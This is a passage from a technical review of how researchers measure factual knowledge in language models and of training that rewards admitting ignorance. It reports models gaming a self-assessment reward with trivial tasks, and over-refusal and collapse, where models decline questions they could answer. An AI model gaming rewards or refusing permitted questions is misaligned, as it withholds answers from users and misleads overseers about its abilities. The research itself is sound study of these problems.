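| HighlyKnown | all correct | not considered | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | not considered | 25% |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 34% |

(The shares come from the paper's own counts. One of its footnotes gives 23% for MaybeKnown and 36% for Unknown.)

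PaLM 2-S always gave Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind, so that fact is HighlyKnown. For the capital of Toledo District in Belize, it gave the correct answer, Punta Gorda, under some prompts and Belmopan under others. Greedy decoding never produced the correct answer, journalist, for Scott McGrew's occupation, but at least one random sample did, so that fact is WeaklyKnown.

The researchers used ten prompts because the solved examples in a prompt affect the model's answer. When they used fewer, the model later answered more of the test questions labelled unknown correctly, which suggests that some had been mislabelled. With all ten, no fine-tuned model answered more than 3.2% of these questions correctly. This suggests that few were mislabelled, but the check can't distinguish facts the model never had from stored facts it still can't recall after supervised fine-tuning.

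How a fact is classified also depends on choices that are easy to overlook, such as which answers the researchers count. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) uses a similar scheme with only three categories, for facts the model always, sometimes or never gets right. Under that scheme, Scott McGrew's occupation would be unknown if the researchers collected only greedy answers, and "maybe known" if they also counted random ones. With 20 prompts, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* puts 5.3% of its facts in the weakly known group and 46.6% in the highly known one. These shares depend on the model and the set of questions as well as the procedure.

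Temperature, one of these choices, sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the software draws a token. At a temperature of 1 the software uses them unchanged, and at 0.5 it squares each one and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the correct one-token answer has a probability of 2% and a single wrong one has 98%. At a temperature of 1, the correct answer has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 160 samples. At 0.5, its probability falls to about 0.04% per sample, and its chance of appearing at least once falls to about 6%. The 2024 study sampled at 0.5 and only from the 40 most probable tokens, whereas Yang and colleagues sampled at 1 with no cut-off. The same fact can therefore be classed as unknown in one study and weakly known in the other.

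The number of samples sets a limit on what their absence can prove. If the correct answer never appears in $n$ independent samples, the highest true rate $p$ that remains plausible at the 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For six samples, $p$ is about 39%, compared with 2.3% for 128 samples and 0.3% for 1,000. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) used six answers to decide what a model knows, one greedy and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B was right all six times on 66.0% of the questions in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and wrong all six times on 30.6%. Only 3.4% fell in between, compared with 42% in the two middle categories of the 2024 study. The two studies used different models and questions, but a handful of low-temperature answers would miss most of the questions a model gets right only some of the time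 in any case.

Facts near the limit can distort comparisons over time. Suppose a model answers certain questions correctly 0.5% of the time. For about 53% of these questions, 128 samples will all miss the answer, and researchers will label the fact "never recalled". If they then draw another 128 samples from the same model, the correct answer will appear for about 47% of the questions with that label. If they had trained the model between the two draws, they might have credited training with facts the model could already recall. When Yang and colleagues compared training sets, they excluded questions with one or two correct answers in 128 samples because these were too hard to distinguish from noise.

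### pass@k and lucky guesses

Researchers often summarise repeated sampling as pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a question whose sampled answers are each correct with probability $p$, the expected value is $1-(1-p)^k$. Replacing $p$ with $c/n$, the fraction of correct answers among $n$ samples, underestimates this value on average.

A small case shows why. Let the true rate be 50% and $k=2$, so that the true pass@2 is 75%. With two samples, there is a 25% chance of no hits, which gives an estimate of 0, a 50% chance of one hit, which gives 75%, and a 25% chance of two hits, which gives 100%. The average estimate is 62.5%. The unbiased estimator instead asks what fraction of all possible groups of $k$ samples, chosen from the $n$ available, contains at least one correct answer:

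$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

In the small case this gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average to the correct 75%. Mistral's four correct answers in thirty about the 1968 prime minister give an estimated pass@8 of 73%, compared with 68% from the naive formula.

Yang and colleagues describe a simpler procedure that counts a question as solved if any of the first $k$ samples is correct. This is also unbiased, but noisier, because it uses only one of the possible groups of $k$ samples. When $k$ equals $n$, the two procedures are identical, and each question contributes either 0 or 1.

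No estimator corrects for lucky guesses. If a question has ten equally plausible answers and the model picks among them at random, the chance that 256 samples all miss the right one is $0.9^{256}$, or about 2 in a trillion. The model would score almost 100% on such questions without knowing any of the answers. If it guessed a birthday at random from 365 dates, 256 samples would include the right one about half the time.

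So pass@k can underestimate or overestimate what a model knows, depending on $k$. With few samples, it misses facts that the model has stored but rarely states, which favours the injection account. If $k$ is large and the questions are guessable, it counts lucky guesses as knowledge, which favours elicitation. The 2024 study's counts are consistent with such overestimation. Only 5% of the questions about which country a place is in were Unknown, compared with 53% of those about where a person was born. Part of the gap may be real, since texts probably mention countries more often than birthplaces, but a model is also likely to name the right country by chance in 160 random draws.

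Average pass@k can also hide changes on individual questions. If training makes 50 answers reachable and 50 others unreachable, the average stays the same. Checking whether the model gained or lost particular facts requires tracking each fact separately.

### Agreement across wordings

*Inside-Out* defines knowledge by averaging over every paraphrase of a question, because a person who knows the capital of France can name it however the question is worded. In their experiments, Gekhman and colleagues used a single wording of each question to save resources.

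*HACK* suggests how much a test can miss when it uses only one prompt wording. Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly all six times and asked them again with different instructions. Some instructions urged the model to be truthful, some imitated a hesitant user, and some were ordinary assistant prompts. Depending on the model, question set and instructions, between 3.7% and 13.9% of the answers became wrong. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate. The new prompts also contained one solved example instead of three, so the wording may not be responsible for all of the change. For any one model, only 29% to 47% of the errors that appeared under either of two types of instruction appeared under both, so testing a single alternative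 wording would find only some of the fragile facts.

When researchers ask a question in several wordings, they have to decide how many the model must answer correctly to count as knowing the fact. If a model has an independent 20% chance of answering correctly under each of ten wordings, it will succeed under at least one of them 89% of the time, and under all ten about once in ten million attempts. Requiring all ten to be correct also excludes facts that most people would say the model knows, since a model with a 95% chance per wording passes all ten only 60% of the time.

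A model that names Jean Chrétien under every wording of the question is consistent but still wrong, so agreement across wordings doesn't show that an answer is correct. Varying the wording is arguably most useful after training. A model that can give a new date only when the question matches the training question word for word has learned little more than a reply to that question.

### Probes on internal activations

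The measures described so far use the model's outputs, whereas a probe, like the classifier that ranked "Volvo Buses" first, uses its activations. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding. For each question, they trained the probe to distinguish the correct answer from a wrong answer that the model had sampled. The probe then scored every candidate answer to the test questions, including the reference answer even when the model had never sampled it.

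Three scores based on the model's output probabilities served as baselines for the probe: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often than the best of these scores did, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, where it was much wider without the "True" score. Some knowledge that seems hidden can therefore be accessed by asking the model to check an answer instead of producing one.

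For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though none of the 1,000 samples was correct. If training led the model to state such an answer, it would look like injection in a sampling test, although the weights already distinguished the right answer from the wrong ones before training.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 9%. All the samples were wrong for 56% of the questions, so a probe that ranked answers at random would reach 9% only if each of those questions had about five wrong candidates, and 1,000 samples on an obscure subject usually produce more. The probe is also unlikely to have simply learned to favour answers the model finds probable, because that would push an answer the model never sampled towards the bottom.

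Recognition is still easier than recall. If asked who married a Norwegian skier, a model might favour the only Norwegian name on the list without having stored anything about the marriage. A probe can also miss knowledge that a more complex classifier would detect, so a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. Training also changes the activations, which makes it harder to compare a model before and after. A probe fitted to the old model may do badly on the new one, while a refitted probe's scores aren't directly comparable with the original's. It would be best to report both.

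### Knowledge and certainty as separate axes

A model can be wrong about a fact it knows, and it can be certain while wrong. Simhi and colleagues sort errors into four kinds, by whether the model knows the fact and whether it is certain of its answer. They measure knowledge with the six-answer test and certainty with one of three scores: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable first tokens, or how much the meaning varies across repeated answers. They choose the certainty threshold on a set with equal numbers of wrong and correct answers, minimising the number of wrong answers above the threshold plus the number of correct answers below it.

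Among errors on questions the model had answered correctly six times out of six, 9% to 43% were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the certainty score. These errors tended to recur across prompts. When certainty was measured by first-token probability on Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors that Llama made under two different prompts overlapped by 26%, compared with 5% for randomly chosen sets of its errors. A model trained to abstain when it is uncertain will therefore keep making confident errors, including errors about facts it could have recalled.

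Certainty scores are also hard to compare before and after training. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A threshold chosen for the base model would therefore label many more of the tuned model's errors as certain. First-token probability can also mislead because a model may assign a high probability to "Pierre" as the start of a name without assigning a high probability to any particular full name.

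To check their knowledge axis, Simhi and colleagues tried steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it answers. The vector points from the average activations for wrong answers towards those for correct ones. They reasoned that this can only help if the fact is already in the weights. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of those on supposedly unknown ones, which suggests that the two groups differ. But roughly four fifths of the errors on known facts remained, so an error that steering fails to correct is weak evidence that the fact is missing. The corrections on supposedly unknown facts could be lucky changes of answer, or facts that the model knew but had not produced in six attempts.

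### An invented test of 1,000 questions

Every measure has errors, so a hypothetical case without them makes the possible outcomes of training easier to see. In this example, a test has 1,000 questions. Before training, researchers sample many answers to each question and find that the model readily recalls 400 of the correct answers, weakly recalls 200 and never recalls 400. They then ask each question once with greedy decoding, and the model gets 430 right and 570 wrong. Next, they train three copies of the model. One learns to abstain, one gets better at recalling what it has stored, and one acquires new facts.

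| | Readily recalled (400) | Weakly recalled (200) | Never recalled (400) | Total correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 380 | 50 | 0 | 430 | 0 | 570 |
| Abstention training | 370 | 30 | 0 | 400 | 420 | 180 |
| Better recall | 390 | 130 | 20 | 540 | 0 | 460 |
| Injection | 380 | 50 | 150 | 580 | 0 | 420 |

Which copy improved most depends on the measure. The abstaining model has the fewest correct answers, but it also makes by far the fewest errors, and 69% of the answers it gives are correct, compared with 58% for the model with injected facts. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a point, the abstaining model scores highest, at +220, even though it gained no correct answers. The model with injected facts scores +160, the one with better recall +80 and the original −140.

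Total accuracy is even less useful for distinguishing better recall from injection. The two models get 54% and 58% of the questions right, and a small change in the mix of questions could reverse their order. Their accuracy in each bin makes them easy to tell apart. Better recall raises accuracy from 25% to 65% on the weakly recalled facts, but only from 0% to 5% on the never recalled ones. Injection leaves accuracy on the weakly recalled facts at 25% and raises it to 37.5% on the never recalled ones.

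The 20 correct answers in the last bin of the better-recall model could be stored facts that the initial sampling missed, lucky guesses, or a small amount of injection. How ambiguous they are depends on how carefully the researchers filled the bin. If they had drawn only six samples per question, a fact that the model recalls 20% of the time would have had a 26% chance of being put in the "never recalled" bin, and better recall of such facts would look like injection. Real training is also likely to mix all three effects, so the pattern across the bins will rarely be this clear.

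### Controls

The bins are only informative if researchers fix them before training. They should also compute the "before" score from fresh samples rather than the ones that defined the bins. Otherwise some questions will seem to improve only because the model was unlucky in the first draw. Testing the untrained model twice shows how large this effect is.

Training and test questions should not share facts, and removing duplicate questions does not ensure this. Yang and colleagues retrieved the ten most similar training questions for each test question, then had a language model judge whether pairs above a similarity threshold asked about the same fact. A question about a person's birthplace and another about the same person's profession counted as different facts, so both could stay. Gekhman and colleagues were stricter in 2024 and let no subject or answer appear in both sets. For a second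 test built from question types not used in training, they also excluded places of death because the training set asked about places of birth.

A test that is fully separate from the training facts is very unlikely to show the result in the table's injection row. Researchers who want to detect injection also need to test the trained facts in new wordings and report those results separately.

Abstentions need their own column, as in the table, and so do hedged answers if the model gives them. Şenol and colleagues use four labels for this purpose. A second run with a prompt that requires an answer would show whether the abstaining model can still give the 30 correct answers it lost.

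Any grader needs to be checked against human judgments, and how good it looks depends heavily on the statistic used. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues labelled 1,080 answers by hand to evaluate the grading. Exact matching had an estimated accuracy of 98% to 99% but recognised only 19% to 40% of the correct answers. Its accuracy was high because most answers were wrong and it rejected nearly everything. Their language-model judge recognised all of the correct answers, and at most 9% of those it accepted were wrong.

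A judge can also favour answers from before or after training. Yang and colleagues checked theirs on 100 of each. It never accepted an answer that people rejected, which is good evidence that the models had not learned to fool it. However, it accepted 45 of the 56 correct answers from before training and 59 of the 64 from after, perhaps because the trained models phrased their answers more plainly. At those rates, a model whose true accuracy stayed at 50% would appear to improve from 40% to 46%, though the sample is too small to be sure that the rates differ. Correcting for them would reduce Llama's gain on Natural Questions only from 16 points to about 13.

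Invented facts provide a negative control. Şenol and colleagues include questions about entities that don't exist, so any confident answer is a fabrication. If training reduces errors on real questions but the model still describes fictitious people, it has probably not learned to recognise its own ignorance. Invented facts can also measure how often a model guesses correctly. Researchers can assign a birth month to each of 120 fictitious officials, keep the list out of training and ask the model for the months. About ten greedy answers will be right by chance, and 128 samples per question will include the correct month for nearly all 120 officials. Results on real birth months are evidence of knowledge only if they exceed these baselines.

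Invented facts are a less suitable stand-in for new knowledge, and Gekhman and colleagues decided against training on them in 2024. An invented fact about an invented person is an unusual case, because most new facts concern subjects already in the model's training data. If the person is real and the fact is false, such as a claim that Barack Obama was born in London, training may have to overwrite existing knowledge, which is a different task from adding new knowledge.

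## Experiments that reward admitting ignorance in short answers

In the invented test, the abstaining model made 390 fewer errors than the original but also gave 30 fewer correct answers. Real experiments that reward a model for saying "I don't know" produce much the same pattern. Training can correct an answer that was wrong before, or lose one that was right because the model now declines or answers wrongly. Most papers publish only totals, which show the difference between the number of corrected and lost answers but not either number. If a model gets 32 of 100 questions right before training and 31 after, it may have lost one answer and corrected none, or lost eleven and corrected ten.

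### A reward with three levels

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, tested the plainest version of the idea. A correct answer earned +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so answering paid if the model was right more than half the time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and a KL penalty of only 0.001, and another language model judged the answers. The tests were Natural Questions, CRAG (a benchmark that supplies up to 50 web pages per question), and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Each model took every test with and without retrieved documents. These are the averages over the four tests, with the declined share computed from the other two:

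| Model and setting | Wrong (%) | Correct (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no documents | 61.4 → 12.9 | 22.7 → 18.6 | 15.9 → 68.5 |
| Llama, no documents | 53.1 → 20.5 | 32.1 → 31.0 | 14.8 → 48.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | 46.5 → 14.6 | 38.6 → 37.6 | 14.9 → 47.8 |
| Llama, with documents | 54.1 → 18.8 | 37.7 → 44.4 | 8.2 → 36.8 |

The rows without documents matter most here, because the models had only their weights to draw on. Llama's errors fell by 32.6 percentage points and its abstentions rose by 33.7, so its correct answers fell by 1.1 points. Qwen's correct answers fell by 4.1 points. If either model corrected some of its wrong answers, it must have lost an even larger number of correct ones. The loss was worst on MuSiQue, where the share of questions Qwen declined rose from 15.4% to 91.1% and the share it answered correctly fell from 7.9% to 3.6%.

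The paper's headline result is for Llama on CRAG with documents, where errors fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Additional correct answers therefore account for about a third of the fall in errors, and additional abstentions for the rest. On CRAG's comparison questions, which name the candidate answers ("Which is larger, A or B?"), errors fell by 23.3 points, while correct answers rose by 19.4 points and abstentions by only 3.9. These percentages fit a set of about 103 questions, each with few possible answers, and the model had documents to read. The improvement may well be real, but it is weak evidence about facts stored in the weights.

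A second training run, which gave both abstentions and wrong answers −1, serves as a control. Llama stopped abstaining. Without documents, its correct answers rose from 32.1% to 36.7% and its errors from 53.1% to 63.3%. If all of this change came from questions it used to decline, it got about 31% of those right, compared with 38% of the questions it had answered before training. The extra correct answers can therefore be explained without new knowledge or better recall. Qwen's result on HotpotQA is harder to explain this way. Its correct answers rose by 9.5 points while its abstentions fell by 14.1, so it would have had to get two thirds of the previously declined questions right, although before training it was right on only 29% of the questions it attempted. Some of its wrong answers probably became correct, through better recall, better combining of facts, or a form of answer that the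 judge accepted more readily.

The model made fewer errors while its number of correct answers stayed flat, which is consistent with a change of strategy but doesn't show whether training also added facts. The researchers didn't sort the test questions by whether the untrained model could ever answer them, so gains on questions it could never answer before could have been offset by losses on others. Still, the reward makes it unlikely that training added facts, because a model can avoid the penalty on a hard question by declining, which is much easier than finding the answer.

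### Does the model decline the right questions?

The trained Llama learned to decline mostly the questions it would have got wrong. Before training, it correctly answered 37.7% of the questions it attempted without documents. If it had dropped questions at random until it answered only 51.5% of them, as the trained model did, it would have been right on about 19% of all questions. The trained model was right on 31.0% of all questions, or 60% of those it attempted.

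The supervised baselines make this result more impressive. To implement R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues drew 256 samples for each training question. If none was correct, they labeled the question "out of knowledge" and replaced its reference answer with "I don't know". They then trained the model on the reference answers. Without documents, the resulting Llama declined 46.6% of the questions, almost the same share as the model trained with reinforcement learning. But it was right on only 19.9% of all questions and on 37% of those it attempted, no better than before training. R-Tuning worked better on Qwen, raising its accuracy on attempted questions from 27% to 46%, but TruthRL raised it to 59%.

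The researchers also report results separately for CRAG questions that almost no method answers correctly. The TruthRL model with documents declined 84.5% of these and answered the other 15.5% incorrectly, while models trained only for accuracy were wrong nearly every time. A model that declined every question would score perfectly on this set, so the 84.5% is meaningful only when compared with the 24% that the model declined across all of CRAG.

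Before training, Llama already seems to have had the information needed to tell which questions it could answer. Wei and colleagues drew several answers from the untrained model and took the most common one. As they drew more answers, errors fell, while correct answers and abstentions both rose. A single greedy answer doesn't use this information, and training may have taught the model to use it. Since no weights had changed, this is arguably their best evidence that training elicits an ability the model already had.

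Even after training, Llama answered many questions that it should have declined. On MuSiQue without documents, it was right on only 34% of its attempts, whereas a model that followed the reward's threshold exactly would be right on more than half of its attempts in any test.

### Why labelling unknown questions did not help

Wei and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell the training algorithm which questions the model can't answer, using the labels from their 256 samples. In this "knowledge-enhanced" version, on out-of-knowledge questions, abstaining earned +1 and any other response earned −1. For Llama with documents, average errors were 18.9%, compared with 18.8% under the simple three-level reward, but correct answers fell from 44.4% to 42.1%.

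GRPO's rescaling of rewards may explain this. Suppose a group of rollouts on a labelled question contains only wrong answers and abstentions. The simple reward gives them −1 and 0, and the enhanced reward gives them −1 and +1. After rescaling, the advantages are identical, so the label has no effect. It changes the advantages only when a correct answer appears, and then it does harm. With one correct answer and seven abstentions, the simple reward gives the correct answer an advantage of +2.65 and each abstention −0.38, while the enhanced reward reverses both signs.

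Such cases will occur because the labels were inexact. The 256 samples came from the untrained model at a temperature of 0.6, with the least likely tokens cut off, whereas the training rollouts used a temperature of 1 and no cut-off. Training could therefore produce answers that the probe was very unlikely to sample. *REIN* (2026), which describes another abstention method, notes the same problem with any boundary estimated from samples.

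The labels did help when Wei and colleagues added them to the two-level reward. Errors fell from 47.7% to 38.3%, while correct answers fell by 2.2 points. This makes sense, since the two-level reward by itself gives a model no reason to abstain on any question. The simple three-level reward doesn't need the labels because each group of rollouts is a new, though small, test of whether the model can answer.

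### KnowRL: rewarding true statements in the reasoning

Some models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a false statement early in the chain can lead to a false conclusion. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *KnowRL: Exploring Knowledgeable Reinforcement Learning for Factuality*, reward the reasoning as well as the answer. (This is a different method from Kale and Dhami's KnowRL, described earlier.) GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into atomic facts and checks each one against relevant Wikipedia text. The total reward has three parts:

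- the share of atomic facts that the text supports, from 0 to 1
- +2 for a correct final answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer
- +1 if the output has the required format and −1 if it doesn't

Considering the final answer alone, answering pays only if the model is right more than two thirds of the time. The researchers trained two 7-billion-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, and later a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model. They tested them on 300 random questions from SimpleQA and 300 from a Chinese counterpart. The published percentages convert exactly into numbers of questions:

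| Test and model | Wrong | Correct | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, DeepSeek 7B | 234 → 173 | 5 → 5 | 61 → 122 |
| SimpleQA, Skywork 7B | 229 → 181 | 7 → 6 | 64 → 113 |
| SimpleQA, DeepSeek 14B | 249 → 205 | 11 → 16 | 40 → 79 |
| ChineseSimpleQA, DeepSeek 7B | 205 → 175 | 18 → 20 | 77 → 105 |
| ChineseSimpleQA, Skywork 7B | 201 → 157 | 27 → 22 | 72 → 121 |

The paper's main result is that the smaller DeepSeek model's error rate on SimpleQA fell from 78.00% to 57.67%. Out of 300 questions, it gave 61 fewer wrong answers and 61 more refusals. The number of correct answers stayed at five, though not necessarily the same five. Only the larger model had a noticeable net gain in correct answers on SimpleQA, and that gain of five questions could be due to chance. The training questions came from other datasets, so this test would in any case miss most of any facts that training had added.

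Ren and colleagues' repeated tests cast doubt on their conclusion that the models learned to recognise their knowledge boundaries. They asked each question five times at a temperature of 0.6. If a model refuses selectively, the share of correct answers among those it gives should rise. For Skywork, this share fell slightly after training, from 7.5% to 7.3% on SimpleQA and from 11.0% to 10.3% on the Chinese questions. In the Chinese test, Skywork gave 975 answers in 1,500 tries before training, 107 of them correct, and 475 answers afterwards, 49 of them correct. Keeping 475 of the original answers at random would have left about 52 correct. The DeepSeek model improved slightly on SimpleQA, from 4.9% to 5.5%, but declined on the Chinese test, from 10.2% to 8.4%. Unlike the Llama model in TruthRL, these models seem to have become more reluctant to answer in general without getting much better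 at judging which answers to withhold.

That difference may come from the questions. When a model knows the answers to only a few percent of them, it has few answerable questions to pick out, and it can get most of the reward by being reluctant to answer any question.

On GPQA Diamond, a reasoning test of graduate-level science questions, Skywork rose from 37.4% to 42.4%, while the smaller DeepSeek model fell from 40.9% to 36.9%. With five answers per question, both improved, DeepSeek by 1.5 points and Skywork by 3.9. Training therefore probably didn't damage reasoning, but the single-run results vary too much to support a stronger conclusion.

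### Which part of the reward teaches refusal

Ren and colleagues also trained the smaller DeepSeek model with parts of the reward removed. Rewarding only the format and the supported facts led to 242 wrong answers out of 300 on SimpleQA, slightly more than before training. Rewarding the format and the final answer, without checking the reasoning, led to 182. The full reward lowered this only to 173. Most of the fall in errors therefore came from rewarding correct answers and refusals, and little from the fact checking. When the researchers replaced their reward with TruthRL's three-level reward in the same set-up, the model gave 183 wrong answers, which is also close to the full reward's 173.

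On the Chinese questions, adding the fact check to the other two parts raised errors from 41.0% to 58.3%, raised correct answers from 4.0% to 6.7%, and cut refusals from 55.0% to 35.0%. One possible reason is that a rollout with no atomic facts scores zero on the fact check, so a model that refuses without reasoning gets less reward than one that first states a few safe facts.

To test whether the refusal reward alone teaches the knowledge boundary, the researchers changed it from +1 to −1, the same as for a wrong answer. Refusals rose at first but later fell, and the final model was wrong on 78.7% of SimpleQA questions, about the same as before training. The later fall is expected, since a guess can never score worse than a refusal under this reward.

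Ren and colleagues attribute the early rise to the penalty for wrong answers and conclude that the refusal reward isn't the only source of boundary learning. But a refusal incurred the same penalty, so the penalty can't explain why the model preferred refusing to being wrong. Refusals probably scored better on another part of the reward. For example, short outputs may have followed the required format more often. Rewarding the format alone increased refusals slightly, from 20.3% to 24.0%. If this explanation is right, the early rise is weak evidence that the model was learning what it knew.

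### Rewarding consistent self-assessment

Kale and Dhami come closer to studying self-knowledge in isolation. Their method, KnowRL, rewards a model for judging its own abilities consistently. In each cycle the model invents about 50 to 60 tasks to judge, and they ran up to 30 cycles with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The models soon began to exploit the reward by writing very easy or needlessly complex tasks on which the judgements would agree. Kale and Dhami then filtered out near-duplicates, implausible text and tasks with giveaway words such as "video".

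One evaluation measured whether a model's later judgement of a task matched its intention when it wrote the task. Llama improved from 33.6% to 43.0%, which is the reported 28% gain relative to its starting score, and Qwen improved from 39.2% to 48.3%. The other evaluation used 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions from a dataset called SelfAware. Llama's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 56.1% to 63.1%, and Qwen's rose from 62.2% to 68.3%. These scores are modest, because if F1 measures how well a model detects one of the two classes, as it usually does, a model that put all 1,000 questions in that class would score 66.7%.

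The paper doesn't report what shares of factual answers were correct, wrong or declined, so readers can't tell how many answers were lost and how many were corrected. Recognising that nobody can answer a question is also a different skill from recognising that one doesn't know the answer to an ordinary question. The improvement in consistency therefore doesn't show that either model would make fewer false statements.

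### Counting lost answers directly

The totals in these experiments would be much more informative if the researchers had tracked individual questions. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) does this for a supervised method called VeriFY. The method trains a model to answer a question, ask itself a related one and answer that, then answer the original question again. If its two answers to the original question disagree, it abstains. Some of the training examples contain false answers, because the model has to see them to learn to catch them. The researchers exclude these false answers from the training loss so that the model doesn't learn to repeat them.

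They compare VeriFY with knowledge probing, which simply trains a model to abstain on questions that it previously got wrong. For both methods they count how often the trained model declined a question that the original had answered correctly. The results on TriviaQA, for the version of VeriFY that excludes the most text, include:

| Model | Wrong (%) | Correct (%) | Declined, originally correct (%) | Other declined (%) |
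|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 22.0 | 77.0 | – | 0.9 |
| With knowledge probing | 6.9 | 64.3 | 13.4 | 15.4 |
| With VeriFY | 10.0 | 74.7 | 4.5 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 14.8 | 79.9 | – | 5.3 |
| With knowledge probing | 9.5 | 70.2 | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| With VeriFY | 9.7 | 75.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |

These figures show more precisely than those from the reinforcement learning studies how much of the fall in errors came from abstention and how much from corrected answers. With VeriFY, Gemma lost 4.5 points of correct answers to abstention, which alone would have reduced its correct answers from 77.0% to 72.5%. It actually got 74.7% right, so at least 2.2 points came from questions it had previously got wrong or declined. New abstentions account for most of the 12-point fall in errors, and corrected answers for a small part. Llama's result is less favourable, because it lost 5.3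 points of correct answers to abstention while its errors fell by only 5.1 points.

Supervised training can thus teach a model to abstain without the heavy losses of R-Tuning or knowledge probing, provided the examples reflect what that model knows. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on examples generated by Qwen2.5-7B, it declined only 1.5% of questions, compared with 15.3% when it trained on examples it had generated itself. This fits Schulman's objection to copying answers from another model, and it helps explain why reinforcement learning, which always uses the model's own answers, suits this task. The two approaches haven't been compared fairly, however, because these models started with much higher scores, on much easier questions, than the models in the TruthRL experiments.

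### Over-refusal and collapse

Over-refusal means declining questions that the model could have answered correctly. Wei and colleagues argue that their model abstains because it genuinely recognizes the boundary of its knowledge, not because it is too cautious. The small net loss of correct answers for Llama largely supports this claim. The claim has less support for Qwen, which lost more than half of its correct answers on MuSiQue, although some of these may have been guesses.

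Ren and colleagues didn't measure false refusals because, they argue, it is hard to establish exactly what a model knows. They offer other evidence that their models hadn't become too conservative, including a test of how much ten responses to an open-ended prompt vary. Variety barely changed, but a model can write varied stories and still refuse factual questions it could answer. Counting correct answers that turn into refusals would be more relevant, and it only requires comparing the outputs before and after training.

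Even that count can mislead, because it treats every correct answer as knowledge. If a model guessed an official's birth month correctly before training and declines the question afterwards, it loses a point but arguably behaves better. Rewards designed to prevent over-refusal have the same problem. *REIN* penalises an abstention if at least one completion in the group is correct. At least one of eight random guesses at a birth month will be correct about half the time, so the model would often be penalised for admitting that it didn't know.

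In the worst case, over-refusal becomes collapse, where the model refuses nearly every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that a reward of 0.05 for refusing led search agents, which look up information before answering, to refuse 99.9% of the time when reinforcement learning started from scratch. Making the reward tiny offers little protection, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, which cancels out the reward's size when a group contains only refusals and wrong answers that score equally badly.

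*KARL* (2026) describes a similar collapse under the reward of +1, 0 and −1 that worked in TruthRL. The outcome may depend on how often the algorithm sees a correct answer. If each rollout has a 30% chance of being correct, 94% of groups of eight contain at least one correct answer, which earns more than an abstention. At 2%, only 15% of groups do, and in nearly all the rest abstention earns the highest reward. Wei and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they replaced their language-model judge with exact string matching, which rejected many correct answers. The resulting model declined 96.4% of CRAG questions and got none right.

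Collapse is hard to reverse because a group that contains only abstentions provides no training signal. Less extreme caution can also permanently limit what the model learns. Suppose a model recalls a fact 30% of the time, and a reward for correct answers would eventually raise this to 80%. A three-level reward favours declining at 30%, so the model may stop trying before its recall improves. *KARL* therefore first encourages the model to find out what it can answer, then teaches it when to abstain.

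## Experiments that reward accuracy in long answers and reasoning

In a short answer, a model can avoid an error only by getting the answer right or declining. In a longer answer, such as a biography, it can also leave out a doubtful date and keep the rest, pad the text with safe statements, or add correct facts that it used to omit. All three raise precision, but only the last makes the answer more informative.

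### A checklist built from the model's own answers

Li and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu developed the Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning Framework (KLCF), whose reward penalises omissions as well as errors. They build a checklist of claims for each question by asking the model, before this training, the same question eight times at a high temperature. They keep the claims that Wikipedia supports, minus duplicates and unimportant details. For the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, the eight answers contained about 38 supported claims on average, and the checklist kept about 11 of them.

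Li and colleagues also fine-tune a copy of the base model on the supported and refuted claims. This truthfulness model estimates the probability that a claim is true without looking anything up, so the training run itself needs no searches.

During reinforcement learning, another model marks each new answer against the checklist. If it finds $N_c$ consistent, $N_x$ contradictory and $N_m$ missing facts, the first two rewards are

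$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{N_c}{N_c+N_x+N_m}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{N_c}{N_c+N_x}.$$

The third is the average truthfulness score $s(c)$ over the $n$ claims in the answer, including those that have nothing to do with the checklist:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} s(c).$$

The factual part of the reward is $\kappa R_{\text{recall}} + \gamma R_{\text{precision}} + \mu R_{\text{truth}}$, with weights that add up to 1. Smaller terms cover general quality, format and length.

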